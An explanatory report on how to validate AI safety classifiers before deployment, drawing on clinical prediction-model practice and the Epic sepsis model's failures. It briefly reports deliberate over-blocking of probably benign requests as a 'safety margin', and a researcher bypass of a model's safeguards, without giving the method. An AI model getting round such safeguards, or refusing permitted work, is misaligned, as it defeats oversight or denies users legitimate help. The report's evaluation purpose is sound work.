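# Staged validation of safety classifiers before deployment

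## What safety classifiers do and how medicine tests its prediction models

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that scores a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation for harm or misuse so that the system around it can act on the score. It usually runs separately from the assistant that answers the user, so a company can retrain it or make it stricter without changing the assistant. AI companies now use these classifiers with their strongest models, especially in biology and cybersecurity, where the same question may come from a researcher or from someone planning an attack. The classifier can therefore err by allowing a request that may help the attacker or by blocking the researcher.

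Nobody has settled how much evidence a company should have before it relies on such a classifier. Medicine has faced a similar problem for longer with clinical prediction models, which are formulas or algorithms that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. Medical researchers recommend testing these models first on data similar to the data used to build them, then on patients from elsewhere, and then in a study of whether using the model benefits patients. Safety classifiers have no accepted testing order. The clinical one is a candidate, though some parts of it fit classifiers better than others.

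### Where a classifier acts

An input classifier scores the prompt before the main model writes anything. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the firm Astroware AI, describes one that anyone can download. For each prompt, it returns a verdict and a harm category from a written policy with 2,940 subcategories. Other guard models grade severity, as Qwen3Guard does with the labels safe, controversial and unsafe. The label normally comes from a numerical score, and the system acts when the score passes a chosen threshold.

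An output classifier scores the reply, often while the main model is still writing it. Scoring the prompt and reply separately can miss harmful exchanges, because a reply can look innocent on its own but harmful next to its prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with a single exchange classifier that scores the reply together with its prompt. The exchange classifier was harder to evade but took about 50% more compute to run.

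To reduce the computation needed, they built a cascade. The first classifier, which needs little computation, scores all traffic and passes only the suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total in one version, to a better classifier that needs more. In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, a small formula applied to the numbers the main model computes internally as it writes. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a similar arrangement. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes fast classifiers that pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model that decides which replies to block. In some higher-risk uses, a classifier on the model's internal activity can also halt a reply midway while a separate check decides whether the text is harmful.

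A classifier can score much more than the user's own words. On Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two models Anthropic released in 2026, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that text the user never typed can therefore cause a block.

### What follows a flag

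The mildest response to a flag is only to log it. A system can also refuse the request, pause the conversation, or hand the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's own apps use this last fallback by default for Fable 5, so one of the less capable Opus models answers instead and the user sees a notice. If users turn the fallback off, the conversation pauses. Developers using the API get a stop signal unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

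Other consequences apply to the whole account rather than a single request. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers. It may then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for a vetted access programme, withdraw the riskiest capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. The company calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", since some of the people affected are doing defensive work.

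The harm from a false flag depends on which of these responses follows. In the first stage of a cascade, it uses a little extra computation and the user never notices, but if it leads to a ban, someone loses their account. Evidence that justifies the first use may fall far short of justifying the second, so calling a classifier "good enough" means little without specifying what will happen to the items it flags. Classifiers also work alongside other safeguards. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), they are one layer between the model's trained refusals and later offline detection of misuse, and the company warns users that its safety checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

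### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose a service receives ten million prompts in a month, of which 1,000 are harmful according to their reference labels, the judgements of harmful or harmless that testers compare with the classifier's output. The classifier flags 95% of the harmful prompts and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,999 | 10,949 |
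| Not flagged | 50 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,051 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Five measures come straight from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all traffic that is truly harmful | 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Sensitivity | Share of harmful items that the classifier flags | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless items that the classifier flags | 9,999 / 9,999,000 = 0.1% |
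| Flag rate | Share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly | 10,949 / 10,000,000 = 0.11% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged items that are truly harmful | 950 / 10,949 = 8.7% |

So about 9% of the flags are right. A reviewer who works through them will open more than ten harmless prompts for each harmful one, even though the classifier misses only one harmful prompt in twenty and wrongly flags only one harmless prompt in a thousand. The general formula is

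$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

In the example, the numerator is 0.0001 × 0.95, or 0.000095. False flags add 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, to the denominator, about ten times as much as the true flags contribute. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because a classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful prompts would still have a PPV of about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise the PPV to just under 50%. Accuracy is no use here, because this classifier is right about 99.90% of the prompts and one that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99%.

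Test sets hide the problem because they contain a far larger share of harmful examples than real traffic does. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, uses 18 datasets that together are 47% malicious. At that prevalence, the classifier in the example would have a PPV of 99.9%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, accounts for this by putting measured sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) into the formula above, along with the prevalence expected in deployment. Any developer with a test result and a rough guess at prevalence can do the same.

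*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows the size of the effect when harmful cases are much less rare. It covers detectors meant to notice when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector had an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.879. AUC is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, that detector gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. A second detector had a higher AUC, 0.936, and about 24% of its alerts were right, but it caught only 68% of attacks at a threshold meant to catch 80%.

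The false positive rate in that study also depended heavily on which harmless cases were tested. The first detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign runs and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. The seven benchmarks in *HaloGuard 1.0* also include prompts chosen to be adversarial or to provoke needless refusals, and most ordinary traffic is easier. Across those benchmarks, the paper's smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, those rates would mean about 475 false flags for each true one, which would make the model unusable for blocking. The true ratio could be far better, but it cannot be determined from the benchmark figures alone.

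AUC is popular partly because calculating it requires neither a threshold nor a prevalence. For the same reason, it does not show how many false alarms to expect. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, traces the point about base rates to the medical statisticians Altman and Bland. It also notes that the major validation studies of pretrial risk tools typically report AUC but rarely PPV at the thresholds in use.

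Flag rate and false positive rate are also easy to confuse, and Anthropic has published one number under both descriptions. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on live traffic without acting on its decisions (a silent run, or shadow deployment) and report that it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". When harm is rare, the two rates are nearly equal (0.11% and 0.10% in the example), so confusing them has little effect on the estimate of how often the system flags harmless exchanges. The confusion matters more for PPV, because a flag rate of 0.05% means 5,000 flags in ten million exchanges, and without labels nobody knows how many were correct.

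Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about one in five of the items it scores 0.2 will be harmful. A classifier trained on data in which half the items were harmful will tend to give scores that are much too high on traffic where only one in 10,000 is harmful. It may still have an excellent AUC, because AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks items.

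The threshold is the score above which the system acts. Lowering it catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, so the choice depends on which error is worse. Anthropic set the threshold for Fable 5 to catch requests that it knew were probably benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this "safety margin" as much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

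### The clinical sequence

*Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) reviews the medical literature and finds wide agreement on three main stages: derivation of the model, which includes internal validation; external validation; and impact analysis. The paper's full list has six stages, because it also includes establishing that the model is needed, assessing its cost-effectiveness, and long-term implementation. Monitoring is not a separate stage on the list, but other medical authors argue for it.

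| Stage | Question |
|---|---|
| Development | Can these inputs predict the outcome at all? |
| Internal validation | How well does the model do on new cases from the same source? |
| External validation | Does the model, unchanged, still work at another time or place, or in another population? |
| Impact study | Do decisions and outcomes improve when people use the model, compared with when they do not? |
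| Implementation | Do people take it up in ordinary practice, at an acceptable cost? |
| Monitoring | Does it still work now? |

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, the first article of a three-part series in the medical journal *BMJ*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) explain that a model often performs excellently on the data used to build it and much worse on other data, even from the same population. Internal validation corrects for some of this overestimate, but it cannot show how the model would perform in a hospital with different patients or record-keeping habits, because the data include no such hospital. Part 2 covers study design and performance measures, and part 3 covers sample size.

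External validation tests a model's predictions, not what people do with them. Cowley and colleagues give the example of the Ottawa Ankle Rule, which helps emergency doctors decide who needs an X-ray. Before the rule, doctors ordered many X-rays that showed no fracture, even though most of them already thought a fracture was highly unlikely, so it wasn't obvious that they needed a better estimate of the risk. The case for the rule rests on later studies in which X-rays and costs fell. By contrast, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* cites a study by Stevenson in which introducing a pretrial risk tool barely changed how many people courts detained.

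Even a successful impact study is evidence only about the places and period it covered. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between places and over time, and conclude that no one can prove a model "always valid". They dislike the word "validated" for the same reason. It suggests a seal of approval, but often means only that someone ran a study described as a validation, possibly a small one with a poor result.

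Cowley and colleagues also set out what each level of evidence permits, using a scheme adapted from Reilly and Evans. A model that has been derived but not validated should not be used clinically. After successful validation in one setting, doctors may use it cautiously for similar patients, and after validation in varied settings they may trust its predictions. Before they let it direct their decisions, they need an impact study, first in one setting and then in several. A safety classifier that gives a human reviewer a score resembles a prediction, while one that blocks replies automatically is a decision rule. By the medical standard, automatic blocking would require evidence that it improves outcomes, which accuracy figures do not provide.

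Cowley and colleagues allow that a model without external validation is "arguably" usable in rare cases, when its developers built it for a single setting. An AI company that trains a classifier on its own traffic for its own product could claim this exception. The argument is weak if the product, its users or its languages change after training, because the setting then no longer matches the training data.

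Medicine follows this sequence inconsistently. Collins and colleagues count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 and more than 300 for cardiovascular disease, and say that very few prediction models are in routine use. Many US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outsiders had published much evidence on it. According to *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), a letter in *Nature Medicine*, impact studies are rare and external validation ends up as the final test before deployment. The letter and the longer *All models are local* (2023) argue for replacing external validation with repeated validation at each site that uses a model. This disagreement about the middle of the sequence is also relevant to software companies, whose "site" is their own live traffic.

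There is also no settled way to grade the evidence. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026), a systematic review, places studies on a scale that runs from development only, through external validation, a released tool, prospective evaluation and an impact study, to regulatory clearance or routine deployment. The review also notes that no established hierarchy grades such studies by how well their authors validated the model, despite the levels in Cowley and colleagues. The scale's top stage is defined by adoption, so a model in routine use could reach it without anyone having studied its impact.

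### Carrying the sequence over to classifiers

Medicine's validation sequence might transfer to safety classifiers because both kinds of model often look for something rare, appear most accurate on the data used to build them, and help only if the action that follows the score is sensible. Three differences make the transfer harder. First, users adapt to get past a classifier, whereas patients do not alter their blood tests to avoid an alarm. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release on June 9, 2026. Second, written policy defines harm, whereas a fracture is a physical fact. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote its rules for which biology requests to block and retrained the classifier on them, after which biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. A validation study done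 under the old rules would have used reference labels that no longer applied. Third, the software changes within weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the Amazon technique in about two weeks, far less time than a multi-hospital validation study takes. The new version flagged more benign coding requests than the old one, so the earlier figures did not carry over. Testing can also be faster, though, because a silent run on a popular product can collect more cases in a month than most clinical studies enrol in total.

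As of December 2026 there seems to be no published proposal to take safety classifiers through the whole clinical sequence, although someone may have suggested it in a forum post. Parts of the sequence do exist. *When Benchmarks Lie* comes closest to external validation, with tests in which the classifier trains on all the datasets but one and is then tested on the one left out. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) provides a precedent for a gate, a point that a model may pass only on stated evidence. MedJUDGE is for language models that grade the output of other models in medicine, not for misuse classifiers. Its first round tests whether the judge is reliable at its task, and a judge that fails any of these tests should not be used. A second round covers safety, with stricter requirements where the clinical risk is higher. The paper describes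 the pass marks as "starting points rather than validated standards", because nobody yet has the data to calibrate them for particular clinical tasks.

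## Clinical models that failed after they were put to use

The Epic Sepsis Model is probably the best-documented case of a clinical model whose use grew faster than the evidence for it. Epic Systems supplies electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, and the model comes with the software. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss cases.

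### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record. A penalty during fitting keeps the weights small so that the model does not learn quirks of its training data. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score between 0 and 100. Epic developed the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals used the model.

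Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the sepsis model on their own hospital's patients, publishing the result in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, reports that 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019 involved sepsis and that the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It still raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Its AUC was 0.63. The PPV was 12%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at the first alert for each patient.

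Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before real use. The study's threshold, a score of 6, was within the range that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than two thirds of the cases, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.63.

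Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is about 7% of the sepsis cases. To find them, staff would have had to evaluate roughly 6,900 hospitalisations with alerts, or 38 for each extra patient. This might be worthwhile if each evaluation takes a nurse two minutes and earlier treatment saves lives, but a study of accuracy does not measure the time evaluations take or the effect of earlier treatment.

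### Suspected causes

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list three likely reasons why Epic's figures for its sepsis model differed from those of outsiders: the model used antibiotics as a predictor, Epic compared its output with non-clinical labels, and the model generalized poorly to other hospitals (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

Epic's labels came from billing codes, which Singh considers a poor guide to who had sepsis because hospitals and departments bill differently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. In Singh's view, the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently; he did not accuse Epic of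 a mistake in its analysis. Other results for version 1 are consistent with his view. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cull and colleagues that used diagnosis codes as labels and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

A sepsis model that uses antibiotic orders as a predictor can look accurate when it is only reflecting the doctor's existing suspicion. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The model takes the order as an input, and its next score is higher. If the test counts scores from the whole stay, this one counts as a correct prediction, although it gave the doctor no new information.

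In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested for this in the records of 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, by cutting off the scores at different points in the stay. The AUC was 0.87 over the whole stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). It fell to 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, close to chance, with only those from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Dutta and colleagues report the study's figure for the period before treatment as 0.47. The drop supports the suspicion about antibiotics and similar inputs but doesn't prove it, because patients are also harder to tell apart early in an illness, whatever inputs a model uses.

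Late alerts were a problem elsewhere too. Harris Health in Houston switched on version 1 of the Epic sepsis model in December 2022, more than a year after the first Michigan study. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the following year's 145,885 encounters in Harris Health's two emergency departments. Sepsis followed within six hours in only 7.6% of the encounters with alerts, and the alerts caught 14.7% of cases in that window. Half of the alerts on patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The PPV over the whole hospital stay was 31%, but that figure counts late alerts as correct. At the same threshold of 6, alerts appeared in 5% of encounters in Houston, compared with 18% in the Michigan study. Most of this difference may be because the Houston study counted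 everyone who came to the emergency department, while the Michigan study counted only admitted patients.

The third suspected cause, poor transfer, shows most clearly in a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 encounters between them. Version 1 did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the results for each hospital, with AUCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. About 12% of patients had sepsis at the two hospitals with the lowest AUCs, compared with 4% to 8% at the others.

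### What version 2 improved

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, months before the first Michigan study came out, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. It released the new version in 2022. Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients.

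Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, using data from just after each system switched it on. Version 1 kept running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. For each health system, the researchers found the cut-off at which version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV |
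|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

On these encounters, version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better in all four health systems at every threshold. It also did well on the test that version 1 had failed in 2024, so Epic appears to have fixed most of the timing problem. When only the scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture were counted, version 2 still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. It typically flagged the cases it caught 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

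Most alerts are still false. At 60% sensitivity, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUC and the lowest false positive rate of the four but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If every score above the cut-off counts as an alert, and an alert is correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

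The cut-offs do not transfer between health systems either. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's cut-off of 14. All four health systems had already retrained the model on their own data, but their scores were still not comparable.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. The model therefore gave a usable warning for about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis patients.

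Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 silently, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 when they judged each hospitalisation by a single score and 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour. The first method gave six false alerts for every true one, and the second gave 24. The first method takes the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, from the whole stay, so it leaves out earlier false alarms on patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Testers of a chat classifier that scores each message as it arrives face the same choice between counting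 flagged conversations and counting flagged messages.

Dutta and colleagues instead varied the definition of sepsis. They ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, and compared the scores with three official definitions. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. The definition that gave the highest AUC did not give the best precision, partly because it counted the fewest cases. They also repeated the timing test and concluded that performance before clinicians recognised sepsis was not significantly worse. However, under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test.

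None of these three studies measured whether patients did better. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that Epic has cited hospital studies that did, and that they found lower odds of death from sepsis and faster antibiotics. Version 1 has stayed in use despite the evidence against it. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it as of August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2.

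### Epic's other tools

Among the several prediction tools Epic sells, the sepsis model had one of the larger gaps between the company's figures and outside tests. Patel and colleagues gathered 22 external validations of Epic tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for each tool with at least two studies.

| What the tool predicts | Pooled AUC in outside studies | AUC reported by Epic |
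|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The deterioration tool performed about as Epic said it would. So did a tool for predicting deaths in intensive care. Only one outside study had tested that tool, so there was no pooled figure, but its AUC was 0.89 in that study and 0.90 in Epic's tests. A hospital that distrusted all of Epic's figures equally would have been wrong about these two tools, and it could not have worked out from the figures alone which ones to believe.

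The averages are a poor guide to any one hospital, because for each of the five tools at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. Patel and colleagues also show that the same cut-off can perform differently in different groups. Among people with metastatic cancer, a score of 45 on the end-of-life tool identified 63% of those who died and wrongly flagged 30% of those who did not. Among people aged 65 or over in the general population, the same score identified 23% and wrongly flagged 2%. The pooled figures may also be too favourable, because hospitals with poor results are less likely to publish them. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run any such tool silently before staff see its output.

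### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Another widely used commercial algorithm failed even though it predicted its target fairly well. US health systems used it to choose which patients with complex needs would get extra help, and it affected millions of people. It predicted each patient's future health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption by comparing Black and White patients with the same risk score, and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

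Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, because Black patients have less access to care. An algorithm that predicts costs correctly will therefore underestimate how ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Validating the algorithm against costs at ten more hospitals would not have helped, because it could have passed every time. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared its scores with patients' health. A safety classifier could fail in the same way if its developers used past account bans as labels for misuse. It might learn to predict whom the old system banned, including people banned wrongly, and it would still score well when tested against more of those bans.

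### An accurate model in a dark room

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had the right target and graded stored photographs of the retina about as well as specialists did. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the work at 11 clinics in Thailand and interviewed nurses to study what happened when they began to use the system.

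The nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly. The system rejected images below a set quality, including about a fifth of the more than 1,800 that nurses submitted in the first months. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which for some meant a long journey and time off work. Slow internet connections also delayed the screening, because each image had to go to a remote server. The study had no comparison group, so its results do not show whether more or fewer patients kept their sight. They do show that accuracy on gradable images is a poor guide to how well a system will work in a clinic where many images fall below that quality.

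Refusing to grade a poor photograph is sensible and probably safer than guessing. The refusals burdened patients because nobody had arranged a good alternative for them. Safety classifiers also receive inputs they cannot judge reliably, such as a blurred screenshot or text in a language missing from the training data, and the system around them needs a rule for handling those inputs.

### How rarely models complete the stages

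Because these cases are famous, they may not be typical. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of 109 articles, published between 1995 and 2020, that each presented a new regression-based prediction model. They then searched everything that had cited these articles up to early 2022.

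Researchers had externally validated 18 of the 109 models (17%) after publication. Another seven had an external validation only in the original article. One model had an impact assessment, in two articles published six and eight years after the model. Both reported a benefit, but neither used a strong design. A model had a 16% chance of being externally validated within ten years, and this chance was about the same for models from before and after 2010.

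Arshi and colleagues also asked the developers whether anyone used their models, and got answers for 34 of the 109. Clinicians had used 17 of those models in practice, at a median of five sites. Of these 17, four had an external validation after development and none had an impact study.

The numbers are small and uncertain. Developers whose models were in use may have been more willing to reply, and some may have exaggerated the use. Citation searches miss studies, so the count probably leaves out a few validations, though the search would have had to miss a great many to change the overall result. The sample also excludes machine-learning models that are not regressions, which are more similar to today's safety classifiers.

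Models whose developers had published a usable form, such as the formula or a scoring chart, were about four times as likely to get an external validation at any given time, probably because outsiders can test only what they can run. Sample size and reported performance made no clear difference. Hospitals that bought Epic's software could at least record its scores and compare them with their own patients' records, but an outside researcher who wants to test a company's internal misuse classifier usually has neither the scores nor the traffic.

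### Which stage would have caught each failure

Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, sort the typical failures of clinical AI by phase: development, validation, deployment and monitoring. They place the cost algorithm under development, which seems right, and the Epic Sepsis Model under deployment, which seems only partly right. Alert fatigue is a deployment failure, but the model's AUC of 0.63 is a validation result that a hospital could have found in a silent run, before any nurse saw an alert. The table below therefore splits the Epic case into several failures. Its last row is a risk more than a documented failure of these models. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied this risk in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* by counting alerts before and during the covid-19 pandemic.

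| Failure | Example | Stage and test that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| The label stands for the wrong thing | Cost used for need; billing codes used for sepsis | Development: compare the label with a direct measure on a sample of cases |
| The inputs reveal what the user already suspects | Antibiotic orders in version 1 | Internal validation: count only scores from before the user acted |
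| Performance drops in other populations | Version 1's AUC of 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals | External validation at several different sites |
| The cut-off does not transfer, or brings too many false alarms | Version 2's cut-offs of 14 to 37 | Silent run at the site that will use the model |
| The model does not fit the place where people use it | Rejected retinal photographs in Thailand | Small live pilot, before a full impact study |
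| Nobody knows whether outcomes improve | All 17 models in use in the Arshi sample | Impact study with a comparison group |
| Patients or practice change after release | Sepsis alerts during the pandemic | Monitoring |

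## Stating the claim, the labels and the pass marks before testing

More data alone would not have settled which patients had sepsis or corrected the cost algorithm's choice of target. Developers of safety classifiers can avoid some of these problems by writing down, before testing, what the classifier is for, how testers will decide whether a flag is right, and which results would be good enough.

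### Writing a claim that a test can refute

"Our classifier detects biological misuse with 95% accuracy" is too vague to test, because two honest testers could get very different results by choosing different requests, users and definitions. The claim below is more specific. Its classifier and figures are invented for illustration.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version 3, with its threshold fixed on 1 March |
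| Harm | Requests for practical help to make, obtain or spread a biological weapon, under version 4 of the company's policy |
| What should pass | Coursework, clinical questions, vaccine research, news |
| Outside the claim | Chemical weapons, medical misinformation |
| Unit | A whole conversation, including the replies |
| Traffic | General users of the chat app and the API in April, without vetted researchers who have wider access |
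| Languages | English, Spanish and Mandarin, tested separately |
| Product surfaces | Typed text and uploaded documents, but not images, voice or web pages that an agent reads |
| Action after a flag | A weaker model answers and the user sees a notice |
| Compared with | The main model without a classifier, and version 2 of the classifier |
| Reference label | Two biologists who cannot see the classifier's score, and a third who settles disagreements |
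| Result | Flags at least 90% of harmful conversations and at most 0.2% of harmless ones in each language |

The traffic row is easy to neglect. In a test on synthetic exchanges, Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons caught almost 95% of the concerning exchanges and flagged none of the harmless ones. That result supports a claim about synthetic exchanges, but real ones may be harder to classify because users paste in long documents and ask half-finished questions.

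The comparison matters because the main model already refuses many harmful requests by itself. Suppose it refuses 800 out of 1,000 and answers the other 200. A classifier that flags 780 of the refused requests and 120 of the answered ones has a sensitivity of 90%, but it stops only 60% of the harmful replies that would otherwise have reached a user.

Anthropic's published list for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers is a good model for defining the harm. It sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, with examples of each, and names topics the classifiers do not cover, such as game cheating and fraud without malware. This helps a tester tell an error from a deliberate choice. For example, a block on ordinary debugging is a false positive, but a block on a scan of publicly accessible systems may be part of the safety margin. The list sets no error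 rates, and Anthropic warns that the classifiers may change, so a tester would still have to add error rates and a date.

The same list shows that a label cannot reliably indicate intent. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, do much the same things as attackers. Anthropic points out that the difference is who does the work and with what authorisation, which the text of a request often does not reveal. "Harmful" in the test data therefore means that a request is in a category the company wants to block, not that the person intended harm.

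Developers should also state which threats a claim leaves out, so that readers can decide whether they agree with the choice. In a 2025 report on its safeguards against weapons misuse, Anthropic described some threats it considered less likely and said that its standard did not require strong assurance against them.

### Who decides what is harmful

The correct reference label depends on which written policy the rater applies, because the policy defines harm. *Shieldstral* (2026) is a technical report on a guard model that takes its policy as a yes/no question. It gives the example of content that suits a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious harm on a mental health platform. The model's training data include many texts that appear twice, labeled "yes" for one question and "no" for another.

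Each label should include the version of the policy that the rater used. When the policy changes, raters need to relabel at least the categories that changed, or the test will count the classifier's decisions as errors when they follow the new rules.

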